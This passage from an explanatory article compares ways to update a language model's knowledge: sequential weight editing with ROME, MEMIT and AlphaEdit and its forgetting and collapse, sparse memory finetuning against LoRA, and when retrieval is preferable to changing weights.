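Facts change continually, so a developer who relied on editing would have to edit the same model repeatedly. An early study, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), found that MEMIT retained earlier edits better than ROME, but that both methods increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts.

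One explanation concerns the size of an edit compared with the model's normal activity. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Ren and colleagues measure the disturbance in each direction as

relative change = change caused by the edit ÷ usual variation in that direction

A change of 0.1 is 1% of the usual variation in a direction where hidden states normally vary by 10, but ten times the usual variation where they normally vary by 0.01. Ren and colleagues found the largest relative changes in the directions where Llama 3.1's hidden states normally vary least. Their theory doesn't assume that those directions are important for the model's answers, so it shows where a model is fragile but not how much harm a given edit will do.

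*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) studies how far the weights can drift as edits accumulate. It gives an upper limit on the drift that grows in proportion to the number of edits if a method ignores earlier ones, logarithmically if it takes them into account, and not at all if it calculates all the edits together. In the paper's tests, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 edits in sequence, while a single batch of 10,000 still worked.

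The team also derived a way to add facts one by one and arrive at the same weights as a single batch, somewhat like updating an average from a running total instead of re-adding all the earlier numbers. Rounding errors can still accumulate. Editing in a batch avoids collapse, but the edited model may still answer poorly. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, no method they tried in batches scored above 30% after 1,000 edits, even when MEMIT made all the edits at once.

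*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced most of AlphaEdit's original results. The method remained stable up to 3,000 edits but deteriorated after about 5,000, and it worked unevenly on newer models. The difference from Liu's figure suggests that the limit depends on the exact model and test. Large numbers of edits also reduced the models' general abilities and affected how they refused unsafe requests, so a developer who updates the names of football coaches this way would have to repeat the safety tests.

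Measures of whether edits succeeded can miss even a model's complete failure on other tasks. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026), three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, after 1,000 edits, including AlphaEdit on a Qwen model, which scored 27.5%. Measured edit success stayed at 100% throughout. The edited models that kept their accuracy were worse at distinguishing good evidence from bad when a passage conflicted with their stored knowledge, which would be a serious drawback in a chatbot that also searches the web.

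### Updating a small, separate memory

Another approach is to build a model whose knowledge is easier to update. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) replaced one feed-forward block of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only a few of them. Training on a new fact changes only the slots most specific to that fact.

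To find them, the researchers borrowed a formula that search engines use to identify distinctive words:

score = share of this batch's memory use × log((B + 1) ÷ (b + 1))

B is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and b is the number of those that use the slot. A slot that accounts for 5% of slot use in the new batch and appears in no ordinary batch scores 0.05 × log(1,001), or about 0.35. If a slot appears in every ordinary batch, it scores zero even if it accounts for 10% of use in the new one. Such a slot probably handles something general, like grammar, and training doesn't change it.

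The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, updating 500 slots at a time. Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model lowered the score by 89%. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, lowered it by 71%, and the model learned no more of the new facts than it did with the slot updates.

LoRA did much better in Öncel's continued pretraining, where it matched full training if the added matrices were large enough. This may be because Öncel's models trained on billions of tokens from many subjects, while Lin's team gave the model one isolated fact at a time. A developer can also easily undo a bad LoRA update, because removing the added matrices restores the original model.

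Most existing models don't have a slot memory, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added one to a finished Qwen model with half a billion weights, and reports quick learning with minimal forgetting. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), each step changed about 1.4 million numbers in the memory of such a model, compared with about 494 million in full fine-tuning. These are very small models, and nobody has shown that the method works as well in one the size of a commercial chatbot.

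### What companies do with their own models

Little public evidence shows which of these methods companies use. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that providers update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation. But an update may change a model's behaviour without adding recent facts, as Cursor's frequent retraining of its programming model does.

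Gemini 3.8 Flash may be an example of continued pretraining, since its knowledge is newer in only some domains, but Google hasn't described how it made the update. No major developer appears to have documented using ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit to correct facts in a public chatbot, which isn't surprising given how these methods perform after a thousand edits.

### When to change the weights

Retrieval is usually better for individual facts that change often. An editor can correct a page in minutes, readers can check the source, and old versions can be kept for questions about the past. Lin and colleagues also describe retrieval as the natural solution for factual questions at present, and hope their method will eventually help with skills and experience that are harder to look up.

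The number of questions also matters, because every search costs money, while a change to the weights costs nothing extra once it is in place. Suppose an update costs $20,000, including new safety tests, and replaces searches that cost 2 cents each. It pays for itself after a million questions. People might ask a coding assistant that many questions about a popular library within days, but Northport may well replace Falk as coach before people have asked a million questions about Falk.

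Newer weights are more useful when a change affects a whole subject. A programmer who moves to a new version of a library needs a model that uses it correctly throughout a program, and fetching a page for every function would be slow. A model that runs on a phone without an internet connection can't search. Up-to-date knowledge also helps a model write better queries and recognise outdated pages. This may partly explain why, in earlier research that Öncel and colleagues cite, accuracy on daily news questions declined after the cutoff even when models had retrieved articles to read.

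For most chatbots, it makes sense to update broad knowledge through continued pretraining or a new model, and to use search for names, prices and current rules. Direct edits are harder to justify. They might suit a company that runs a small model offline and needs to correct a few dozen facts before its next full update, as long as it tests the model's complete answers and general abilities afterward. If the model can read a short list of corrections in its context, providing that list is simpler and doesn't risk damaging the weights.
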